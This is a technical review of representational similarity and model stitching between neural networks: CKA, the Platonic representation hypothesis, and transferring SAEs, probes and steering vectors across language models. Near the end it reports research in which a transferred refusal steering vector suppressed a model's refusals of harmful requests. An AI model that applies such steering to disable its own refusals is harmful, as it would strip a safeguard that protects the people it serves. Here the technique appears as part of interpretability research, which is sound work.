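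Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian hypothesis.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this compares a local measure that uses no distances with a global one that does. They added a global measure without distances, which links all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure also rose with model size after the correction. When they required the link lengths to agree as well, scores fell sharply at both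 the local and global scales. At a setting where a 1% mismatch in length removes about two-thirds of a link's credit, less than 6% of the original score was left. That requirement is very strict, so the fall itself proves little. The rise with model size also flattened as the requirement got stricter, which is more informative.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found problems with both studies. About 88% of the links that two trees had in common joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the "global" measure was mostly local. They also found that correcting the best score over all layers can create a downward trend by itself. In the LLaMA-1 family, with only three model sizes, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into −0.85. At a fixed layer, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tried.

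But that result used Huh and colleagues' way of preparing the activations, which clips extreme values. Without clipping, the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed in the one family for which this check was reported. It's hard to put much weight on a trend whose direction depends on clipping, and Shi and colleagues leave the question of global convergence open.

The most damaging evidence against the hypothesis probably comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). With only 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it, so two models can agree just because the collection contains no closer ones. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model, again with ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. As a control, they compared pairs of vision models and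 pairs of language models on the enlarged collections, and these pairs still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62.

When the number of neighbours grew with the size of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady. Image and text models therefore seem to agree on broad categories but disagree on the finer arrangement within them. Longer captions raised the overlap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The rise in overlap with model strength that Huh and colleagues reported also weakened for newer models. Among 55 language models, those stronger than the ones Huh and colleagues had tested did not continue the rise when strength was measured by a reasoning benchmark, though they partly did on some older language benchmarks.

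Koepke and colleagues also found the problem from the worked example in real models. On a standard set of photographs, three principal components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. When they ranked all the distances between inputs using only those three components, agreement between the vision and language models' rankings was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55. Those components weren't noise, because each model's agreement with its own full ranking kept rising as they were added.

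For moving a feature from one language model to another, the controls are more relevant than the main result. In these controls, the distances between captions of the same kind of object had almost the same ranking in six language models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This shows that language models have a lot in common, even at a fine scale. But the captions described photographs, and we don't know whether the rankings would match as closely for requests that matter only to a safety monitor.

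### From whole networks to single features

All these scores describe input roles, because they depend only on which inputs produce which activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) apply CKA to output roles instead. For each word, they compute the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. They then check whether words with similar directions in one model also have similar directions in another.

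Across 23 language models from five families, the average CKA between late layers of models from different families was 0.78. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Much of the agreement comes from the final step, where a model converts its last activation into scores for words, since that step alone gave a CKA of 0.64.

Murphy and Brostow also tested individual directions, which similarity scores can't measure. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words. Directions moved by the rotation had 92% of the steering effect of those moved by an unrestricted linear map. This is good evidence that the output roles of ordinary words correspond across models. It may not extend to a feature like "harmful request", which doesn't make any single word more likely.

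A high similarity score is a reason to expect that a simple map between two models exists and will carry over the distinctions that account for most of the variation. It gives almost no support to the label on any particular direction, especially a rare or faint one. In McCann's copies of Pythia-70m, for example, a fitted rotation restored most of a dictionary's reconstruction but only part of each latent's input role. A low score doesn't show that a feature is missing, as network D illustrates. To check a particular feature, researchers have to fit the map and then test the feature on inputs they didn't use for fitting, looking at both what activates it and how it affects the output.

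## Model stitching and what a successful stitch proves

Similarity scores ignore the weights that act on a network's activations, but model stitching uses them. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, pass the result through a simple fitted map, and feed that into the later layers of another network. Experiments published in 2025 show that even if this hybrid works about as well as the second network does on its own, the two networks don't necessarily represent the same information.

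### The procedure

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. Researchers freeze both and train only the map between them, called the stitch. For an input x, the hybrid computes

output = back(M · front(x) + b)

where front is the sender's early layers, back is the receiver's later layers, and the matrix M and vector b make up the stitch. In a transformer the same M and b apply to every token, and in an image network they apply to every position in the picture. The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. The usual measure of success is the stitching penalty, which is the hybrid's error minus the receiver's own error.

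*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method with AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, as the receiver. AlexNet's own top guess was wrong for 43% of test pictures. Plugging in another network's early layers without a stitch raised the error above 99%, as expected for networks with different coordinates. With a stitch after the first layer, the error returned to 43%. With a stitch after the fifth layer, it was 50% for a sender trained on the same pictures and 65% for one trained to recognise places. Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether different networks capture the same visual information, and they treated a hybrid that performs as well as the original as evidence that the networks do.

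In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) stitched image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and found penalties of at most about 3% at every layer. Networks trained without labels also stitched well into networks trained with them. When the sender was trained on 25,000 pictures and the receiver on 10,000, the stitched network did better than the original receiver. They concluded that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and that better networks learn better versions of them. To check that the stitch alone didn't explain the low penalties, they also tried an untrained sender and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

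Stitching fixes some faults of similarity scores. In the previous section's example, CKA scored network C as much more similar to network A than network D was, even though C had lost the harm feature and D had kept it. Suppose A is the receiver and its later layers refuse a request whenever the second entry of the activation is positive. A stitch from D only has to rescale the two entries for the hybrid to refuse exactly the harmful requests.

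No stitch from network C can make the stitched second entry positive for both harmful requests and negative for both harmless ones. C's activations are (3, 1) and (−3, −1) for the harmful requests and (3, −1) and (−3, 1) for the harmless ones. Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the stitched second entry must have the same average over the harmful requests as over the harmless ones.

### Labels or activations as the target

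There are two main ways to train a stitch. Task-loss matching adjusts M and b until the hybrid gives the right answers, minimising

average of L(back(M · front(x) + b), y)

where y is the correct label and L is the usual classification loss. (Some researchers use the receiver's own output in place of y.) Direct matching ignores the answers and minimises

average of ‖M · front(x) + b − r(x)‖

where r(x) is the activation that the receiver itself computes for x at that layer. With squared distances this is ordinary least squares, and it needs no labels.

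Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared task-loss matching with direct matching on networks with the same design but different seeds. Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect accuracy in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. At its worst position, after the first convolution, it still kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching often worked fairly well, but at several layers the stitched network's accuracy collapsed.

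Like CKA, direct matching gives the most weight to the largest directions in the activations, whether or not later layers use them. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen this when they fitted maps to undo the effect of turning pictures upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained on labels gave much lower classification error than maps trained to match the original activations, even though they reproduced those activations less accurately.

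Task-loss matching has the opposite problem, because nothing keeps the stitched activations close to those the receiver normally computes. Suppose one entry of the receiver's activation, z, is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the receiver refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). If the stitch maps harmful requests to z = 1, the refusal probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At z = 10, the probability is almost 1 and the loss is almost zero. Training on labels therefore pushes z towards values that the receiver never produces itself, which direct matching would penalise heavily.

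Balogh and Jelasity found that, in real networks, a stitch can produce an accurate hybrid while giving the receiver activations unlike its own. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's own activations from unusual ones. For most pairs of layers, the detector separated the output of task-loss stitches from normal activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1, even though the hybrids were very accurate. Direct matching produced normal-looking activations whenever its hybrids were accurate.

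They also stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network. A layer should match itself best, since a stitch that changes nothing is already perfect. With task-loss matching, the best match was the layer itself only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in ViT-Ti. With direct matching, it was the layer itself every time. Noise may affect which stitch ranks first when many do almost equally well, so I'd put less weight on the exact percentages than on how high distant layers scored.

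In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every ordered pair of 16 small ResNet designs at every combination of blocks. A sender's layer could be stitched with high accuracy into almost any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitching early layers into late ones worked much less well.

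A late layer may be able to stand in for an early one because late layers keep more detail about the picture than people assume. Or late layers may keep little except the class, and the stitch may not need to pass on anything else. Hernandez and colleagues also suggested that the stitch might build an artificial activation that happens to lead the receiver to the right answer. They compared the distances between stitched and normal activations, but the results were inconclusive. Balogh and Jelasity's detectors make the artificial-activation explanation more plausible, and it is compatible with late layers passing on only the class.

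### Colours and noise in a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks they knew used different information. They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so that every 0 was on red, for example, and a network could identify the class from either shape or colour. They trained one ResNet-18 on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on plain patches of colour with no digits.

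They stitched the colour network into the shape network and trained the stitch on pictures in which colour and digit agreed. With the stitch placed before the first block of layers, the hybrid was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible.

One objection is that the pictures contained digits, so information about shape could have passed through the colour network's early layers even though that network never learned to use it. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They took a receiver that had been trained on ordinary grey digits and scored 99.0% on that task, then trained and tested the stitch on patches of plain colour, with each colour assigned a digit class as its label. The hybrid scored 100% at every position they tried.

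Next they used no sender. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 training examples of each by adding a little noise. They fed these through a stitch into a digit classifier and again found full compatibility.

The table gives the results for larger networks, which use the ResNet-50 design. ImageNet is a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The stylised version replaces each picture's texture, so a network has to rely on shape. In the birdsong case, photographs from ten ImageNet classes go through an ImageNet network and then into the later layers of a network that classifies recordings of ten bird species. The last column gives the standard that Smith and colleagues set for a hybrid.

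| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the last layer | Standard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds, because the hybrid beat the birdsong network only when the stitch came just before the last layer. That layer is itself a linear map, so the hybrid is little more than a new linear classifier trained on the ImageNet network's activations and uses almost nothing of the birdsong network. The noise result is much stronger, because most of the receiver's blocks still processed the stitched activations.

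The untrained sender that Bansal and colleagues used as a control doesn't reveal the problem here. When Smith and colleagues passed the colour patches through an untrained network and into a digit classifier, the hybrid again scored 100% at every position. Plain colours are so easy to tell apart that even random layers keep them separate.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. We can see why with some linear algebra. Suppose the activations form k tight clusters, one per class, with centres c₁, …, cₖ. For each class i, pick any activation tᵢ that the receiver's later layers assign to that class. If the centres are linearly independent, as random vectors in a space of k or more dimensions almost always are, then some matrix M satisfies

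M cᵢ = tᵢ for every i.

The stitch maps an activation near a centre, cᵢ + e, to tᵢ + Me. The receiver gives tᵢ + Me the same class as tᵢ if Me is small.

The argument doesn't depend on what the members of a cluster have in common. They could be red patches, pictures of a 0, or copies of a random vector. It also works for any pairing of clusters with classes, and ten clusters have 3,628,800 pairings. The labels used in training pick one of them. (In an image network M must be the same at every position, which makes the construction harder. This may be one reason that noise failed at the earliest positions in ImageNet, though Smith and colleagues suggest longer training might have helped.)

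Smith and colleagues used a single network to show that a stitch can pair the sender's clusters with the receiver's in more than one way. They cut a digit classifier in two, stitched it back together, and trained the stitch with every label moved up by one, so a picture of a 7 was labeled 8. When the cut was at a later layer, the stitched network learned the shifted labels about as well as the original had learned the true ones. The sender's vectors and the receiver were unchanged, but the stitch had changed which digit each cluster stood for.

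If clustering is the explanation, blurring the clusters should make stitching harder. When Smith and colleagues increased the spread of the noise from 0.5 to 1.0, a digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop is small but consistent with the clustering explanation.

The same thing could happen with features that matter for safety. Suppose a sender separates French from English but carries no information about harm, and every harmful request in the stitching data is in French. If the receiver refuses harmful requests, the stitch will learn to map French activations to ones that make the receiver refuse. The hybrid will look perfect on test data with the same coincidence, but it will refuse a recipe request written in French and answer a harmful request written in English.

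### Stricter tests

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it doesn't use labels and doesn't reward unusual activations. In their tests on image classifiers, the accuracy of directly matched hybrids tracked differences in how well linear probes worked on the two layers, often better than CKA did. But direct matching is still a weak test of whether two networks use the same cues. If colour and digit always agree in the data, a sender that detects only colour can predict much of the receiver's activation, because most of what the receiver computes at a late layer depends on which digit the image shows.

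Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) confirmed in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that direct matching can fail this way, and proposed a test that also takes into account what the sender discards. For each training picture x, they adjust random noise until the sender's early layers give almost the same activation for it as for x. They then train the stitch on the resulting input, x′, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary pictures.

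For example, a sender that detects only colour produces the same activation for a red 0 and a red 7, so x could be the 0 and x′ the 7. The receiver outputs "7" for x′, and the stitch learns to produce that output. When the hybrid is tested on the red 0, the sender's activation is the same, so the hybrid outputs "7" while the receiver alone outputs "0". The hybrid's output matches the receiver's only if inputs that produce the same activation in the sender also produce the same output in the receiver. The method needs the receiver's outputs as targets because keeping the original label "0" for x′ would remove this conflict.

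Athanasiadis and colleagues applied the stricter test to ResNet-18 classifiers of small photographs in ten classes. One sender was trained on pictures in which a coloured pixel gave away the class. When it was stitched into a normal receiver at late layers in the ordinary way, the result agreed closely with the receiver's outputs, whether the stitch was trained to match labels, outputs or activations. Under the stricter test, agreement fell to chance when the target was outputs or activations. It fell less for a sender whose layers before the final one were trained without labels, and less again for one that differed from the receiver only in its random seed. The test also mostly stopped stitches from using giveaway pixels that neither network had seen in training.

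The main problem with this test is that x′ starts as noise and may not look like any real picture. A low score could mean that the networks respond differently to strange inputs while using the same cues on ordinary ones. The experiments give some reason to suspect this, since networks trained to resist small adversarial changes scored higher with one another than other pairs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that nobody has a true measure of functional similarity to check the test against, and they studied only image classifiers.

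Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, deal with a different weakness. They define two representations Z₁ and Z₂ as functionally similar for a task Y when neither adds information about Y to the other:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

They then prove that this holds exactly when a perfect stitch exists in both directions, so a single good stitch establishes only half of the claim. The proof assumes ideal later layers and no limit on how complex the stitch can be. If Z₁ contains all the information about Y that Z₂ does, some stitch can pass it on. Conversely, a stitch only processes its input, so it can't add information about Y that Z₁ lacked.

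For real stitches, which are limited, the score is the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's, calculated in both directions, with the lower value kept. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, the two directions often gave quite different results. Hernandez and colleagues found the odd result that a late layer can stitch well into an early one. Under this rule, the two layers aren't similar if the reverse stitch fails.

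But the two-way rule doesn't solve the colour problem. On pictures where colour and digit always agree, Smith and colleagues found that the shape network also stitched well into the colour network, raising its accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5% at the earliest position. Under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, a perfect colour detector and a perfect shape detector would be functionally similar on those pictures. In a sense this is correct, since either one determines the label, but they would stop being similar if the backgrounds changed.

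### What success and failure license

A successful stitch trained on task loss shows that, on data like the test data, a simple map can separate the relevant classes in the sending network's activations, and the receiving network's later layers can turn the map's output into the right answers. This is close to what a probe shows. It doesn't show that the two networks detect the same property, so it isn't a reason to copy a direction's label from one network to the matching direction in the other.

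A stitched network that outperforms the receiver doesn't show that the sender has better representations. In the experiments with colour and shape, each network improved when it received the other's early layers, and they can't both be better than each other. Stitching the shape network into itself also raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch itself must have contributed something. An imperfect match may even be preferable when the goal is to build a stronger network. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) suggests that if a stitch exactly reproduced the receiver's activations, the sender couldn't add anything.

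A successful direct match is better evidence, especially if the hybrid is also accurate and works in both directions. It shows that the sender's activations largely predict the ones the receiver normally computes. To find out whether both models rely on the same cue, researchers need test inputs on which the likely cues would give different answers, such as harmful requests in English and harmless ones in French.

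A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity still accept failures of task-loss matching as evidence that two representations differ functionally, because the method is so permissive. But training may have missed a good stitch. When Smith and colleagues retrained one poor stitch from noise into VGG19, another image network, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the starting point. Even a properly trained stitch can fail if the map it needs isn't linear or the receiver's later layers depend on information the sender lacks. A failed direct match is even weaker evidence, because the error may lie in a small direction that matters a lot to the later layers.

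A successful stitch also proves more when the task requires finer distinctions. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. Classifying ten digits is a very coarse test. A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of next tokens, so a hybrid that matched only a few clusters would predict poorly. I therefore expect a good stitch between language models, like those researchers use to move single features between them, to preserve much more than the digit stitches did. It could still lose a rare feature like "harmful request", because a feature that affects few tokens contributes little to the average loss.

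## Transferring features between models of different sizes

Companies often release a model in several sizes, trained on similar text with the same tokenizer. Interpretability tools cost more to build for the larger sizes, so researchers would like to build a dictionary or a probe for the small model and transfer it to the larger ones. The activation vectors have different lengths (2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B), so researchers can't match them by reordering coordinates and have to fit a more general map. *ConTrans* (2024) used ordinary least squares on 2,000 sentences to move concept vectors from weaker models to stronger ones. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAEs, probes and steering vectors, and checked which individual latents kept their roles.

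### Two maps that nearly undo each other

Call the small model A and the large one B. Chen and colleagues fit an affine map in each direction:

h_B ≈ U h_A + u

h_A ≈ D h_B + d

They run both models on the same web text and choose U, D, u and d to minimise the average of

‖U h_A + u − h_B‖² + ‖D h_B + d − h_A‖² + α‖D(U h_A + u) + d − h_A‖² + α‖U(D h_B + d) + u − h_B‖²

The first two terms are the direct matching from the previous section, applied once in each direction. The other two penalise round trips that don't return to where they started. The experiments use α = 1 and pair each chosen layer of A with the layer of B that has the highest SVCCA score.

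Chen and colleagues tested the maps by stitching the models together in both directions. The table gives the next-token loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

| Small / large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M / 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
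| GPT-2 small / medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B / 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues take these losses as support for weak universality, the idea that models trained on the same data share many of their features. The GPT-2 result fits this idea well, since the hybrid with GPT-2 small's early layers does as well as GPT-2 small alone, roughly what we'd expect if those layers limit the information available. The Gemma hybrid is harder to call a success. A loss of 2.36 is like choosing between about 11 equally likely tokens, and 3.28 is like choosing between about 27, so the hybrid is clearly worse than either of its parts.

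A round trip from the small model, A, to the large one, B, and back adds at most 0.02 to the loss. But this trip only applies U and then D, without running any of B's layers, and a list of 3,584 numbers can easily hold the information in a list of 2,304. The small increase in loss therefore doesn't show that B represents A's features.

### Turning one dictionary into another

To use A's SAE on B, we can map B's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up:

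z = σ(W_enc(D h_B + d) + b_enc)

ĥ_B = U(W_dec z + b_dec) + u

Multiplying this out gives an ordinary SAE for B, with the weights

W_enc′ = W_enc D and b_enc′ = W_enc d + b_enc

W_dec′ = U W_dec and b_dec′ = U b_dec + u

Transferring a latent therefore uses D for the vector that detects it and U for the vector it writes. The two methods give the same result for a rotation but not for a general map, where confusing them can ruin the transfer.

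Suppose A's activation is (f, p), where f measures how French the text is and p how polite it is. Suppose B's activation is (f + p, p, c), where c measures how Canadian the French is, which A doesn't represent. To read f in B, we subtract the second entry from the first, so the vector that detects f changes from (1, 0) in A to (1, −1, 0) in B. To raise f by 1 in B, we add (1, 0, 0). A probe using (1, 0, 0) would measure f + p, so very polite English could set it off. Steering with (1, −1, 0) would raise f by 2 and lower p by 1.

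Sadeghi and Becker tested both the correct and the wrong rules on real models, using maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for probes kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. The figure was −10% to 17% when the same probes were moved by the rule for steering vectors. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma by the rule for steering vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and almost none of it when moved by the rule for probes.

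### What the transferred dictionary misses

When Chen and colleagues transferred an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model, its unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Unexplained variance rose from 0.17 to 0.52 in the Pythia pair and from 0.11 to 0.39 in the GPT-2 pair.

They partly attribute this to a limit on rank. In the example, D drops the third entry of B's activation and U never writes to it, so European and Canadian French get the same code however many latents the dictionary has. U has one column for each entry of A's activation, so W_dec′ has rank at most 2,304 in the Gemma pair, and the reconstruction can't vary in the other 1,280 dimensions of the 9B model's activations. This alone would lose 36% of the variation if those activations varied equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a well-chosen map could lose far less.

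Rank probably isn't the main problem, at least in GPT-2. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations to GPT-2 small and back limits rank just as much, but it adds only 0.04 to the next-token loss. With the SAE applied between the two mappings, the loss rises by 0.96, even though the same SAE adds only 0.08 in its own model. The gap is also large in Pythia (0.15 without the SAE and 2.16 with it) and smaller in Gemma (0.30 and 0.85). Much of the damage probably occurs because the mapped activations differ from the ones the SAE learned to reconstruct.

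Further training can repair the dictionary. In Pythia 160M, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This counts the computation for the stitch, which is about 1% of a full SAE training run. It doesn't count training the small model's SAE, which takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large model's, so the method saves computation only for someone who already has the small model's SAE or wants both. For small dictionaries, the stitch took more computation than it saved.

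This saving doesn't automatically extend to labelling, because training can change any latent and a researcher would have to check the old labels again. The written vectors turned less during training than vectors that started in random directions, but we would expect that of any reasonable starting point.

### Probes and language steering

A map between models has to preserve much less to transfer a single probe direction than to transfer a whole dictionary. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to Pythia 160M's activations after mapping these into the smaller model's space. On average across eight classification datasets, the probes were about as accurate as those trained directly on the larger model.

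They also built probes from a few latents of the transferred SAE. These worked fairly well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same latents fixed this, so the latents could still separate the classes and only their weights or the cutoff needed to change.

For steering, Chen and colleagues took the difference of means between text in another European language and English text. They then tested whether the model answered 163 prompts in that language, although no prompt asked for it. After moving a vector, they measured again how strongly to apply it in the new model. These are some of the results for the Gemma pair:

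| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better. The Greek vector works very well in the small model, so its failure after transfer must come from the map or from how the 9B model responds to the mapped vector, rather than from the small model's knowledge of Greek. The map is a likely cause, because mistakes on Greek add very little to an average error over mostly English web pages.

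For French, by contrast, the 9B model's own vector hardly works, and the borrowed one works much better. The same is true for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. This makes the native vector a poor standard for judging transfer. Chen and colleagues score each language by the ratio of transferred to native performance, capped at 1, so French counts as a perfect transfer. They set the ratio to zero, a complete failure, for languages like Latvian, where neither vector works.

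Steering vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well, particularly from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the special tokens that mark turns in a chat caused this. They computed the vectors at the end of the prompt, near such tokens, but the text used to fit the maps didn't contain any.

### Which latents kept their roles

To compare a latent before and after transfer, Chen and colleagues use a score called attribution correlation. At each token, they multiply the latent's activation by its weight for the actual next token, which they get by projecting the vector the latent writes directly onto the vocabulary. For example, if a French latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for the next token, "le", the product is 1. They do the same for the transferred latent in the other model, then correlate the two sets of products across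 many tokens.

The score covers both the input role and the output role, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention. If D predicts A's activations well from B's, the transferred latent will be active on similar text whether or not B's later layers use it. The weights for the vocabulary also leave out any effect the latent has through those later layers. Correlation ignores size, so products of 0, 2, 0 and 4 in one model correlate perfectly with 0, 0.02, 0 and 0.04 in the other, although the second latent has a hundredth of the effect. To find out what a latent does in B, researchers have to change it and observe B's behaviour.

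Chen and colleagues used this score to compare features of sentence structure with features of meaning. They had a language model rewrite each sentence several times, keeping the grammar and replacing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that was active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. Any other active latent, such as one for food, counted as semantic.

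In the GPT-2 pair, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. The other two pairs looked similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and keep roughly the same structural features. They also note that structural latents are active more often and account for more variation, so the fitting procedure favors preserving them. A semantic latent that transfers badly may therefore have a good counterpart in B that the map missed. Sorting latents into structural and semantic is also noisy, since a latent for the word "But" would count as structural.

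A few latents have functions that are easier to check than a topic. Two latents in GPT-2 small write long vectors that lie mostly in directions with little direct effect on the vocabulary scores. Latents like these seem to adjust the model's confidence without favouring particular words, and the two in GPT-2 small kept these properties after the transfer.

Another latent turns off an attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. A head often does nothing useful when it attends to this marker. When Chen and colleagues removed the latent's contribution to the head's input, attention to the marker fell. After moving the latent to GPT-2 medium, they found a head where the same thing happened, but in a different head the latent pulled attention away from the marker.

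If both effects are real, the latent's output role depends on which head reads it, and "turns off attention" is too simple a label for the larger model. However, GPT-2 medium has more than 200 attention heads after this layer. Some might show one effect or the other for almost any direction, so it would help to compare the latent with random directions.

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

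Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a general explanation for why these transfers work. They hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map relates the activations at some layer of one to those at some layer of the other, at least approximately, on all inputs like those they were trained on.

The argument assumes that both models compress the same universal set of features. Let s be the uncompressed vector for some input. Then

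h_A = P_A s + b_A and h_B = P_B s + b_B

for some matrices P_A and P_B. To get from A to B, we undo the first compression and apply the second:

h_B ≈ P_B P_A⁺(h_A − b_A) + b_B

where P_A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P_A, which undoes it as far as possible. This requires the same features to be active with the same strength in both models. It also requires P_A to keep everything that P_B keeps. In the earlier example, A has already dropped the difference between European and Canadian French, and no map can bring it back. The hypothesis is therefore most likely to fail for the features that a larger model adds.

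As evidence for the shared features, Bello and colleagues predicted the decoder vectors of a Gemma 2 2B SAE from those of a Gemma 2 9B SAE. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, and the fit left an error of about 114 (the square root of the summed squared errors). They consider this error small because random matrices gave larger ones.

But SAE training usually fixes the length of each written vector at 1, so the 2B matrix has a total size of only √16,384 = 128. Predicting it from 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113. The result therefore looks like chance, and the random matrices may have had larger entries. We should also expect a chance result, because there is no reason for latent 4112 in one dictionary to correspond to latent 4112 in another.

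The steering tests are better evidence. Bello and colleagues fitted a map on general text and used it to move a refusal vector from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model. The moved vector suppressed refusals of harmful requests about as well as the 9B model's own vector, and moving a vector from 9B to 2B also worked. They tested only 15 responses at each steering strength, but the effect was large.

They also compared the 9B model's answers to multiple-choice questions with its own vectors and with transferred ones, and found high correlations on most tasks. These correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because both sets of answers come from the same model on the same questions and would correlate strongly even if neither vector had any effect.

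When they move a steering vector v, they add the map's offset u to it, which is questionable. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel: (U(h + v) + u) − (Uh + u) = Uv. Adding it gives every moved vector the same extra component, regardless of the concept. Chen and colleagues leave the offset out.

### Nonlinear maps and other model families

Affine maps haven't always worked. Bello and colleagues report that *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) had mixed or negative results with them and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder. Oozeer's team also trained their map on the same data from which they derived the steering vectors. This helps the map preserve the contrast of interest, but also makes it easier for the map to pick up a coincidence in that data, as the misleading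 stitches between image classifiers did.

A nonlinear map also changes what it means to transfer a direction. Under an affine map, adding v in one model always corresponds to adding Uv in the other. If the map f is nonlinear, the corresponding shift is f(h + v) − f(h), which depends on the activation h. The shift therefore varies by input, and the feature's label may not apply to any single vector in the second model.

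In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) make the choice of layer depend on the input as well. Their method, MATCHA, builds each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers, then applies a nonlinear map. They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

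In mappings from smaller models to larger ones, the nearest real activation to the mapped one came from the correct prompt 81% of the time, compared with 69% when each target layer could use only the source layer at the same relative depth. The gap was largest between models from different families. So a feature at one layer may have no counterpart at any single layer of another model. Even with MATCHA, probes for made-up answers reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69 on another model's activations, compared with about 0.6 when each pair of layers had its own linear map.

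Models from different families also split text into tokens differently. Tedeschini, in *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, gives the example of "sunglasses", which could be one token in one model and two in another. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pairs tokens by their position in the string of characters. Sudakov and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the last token of each prompt. Tedeschini stitched Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into working hybrids, but the stitched activations formed clusters separate from the receiving model's own activations. This is much like the unusual activations in stitched image classifiers.

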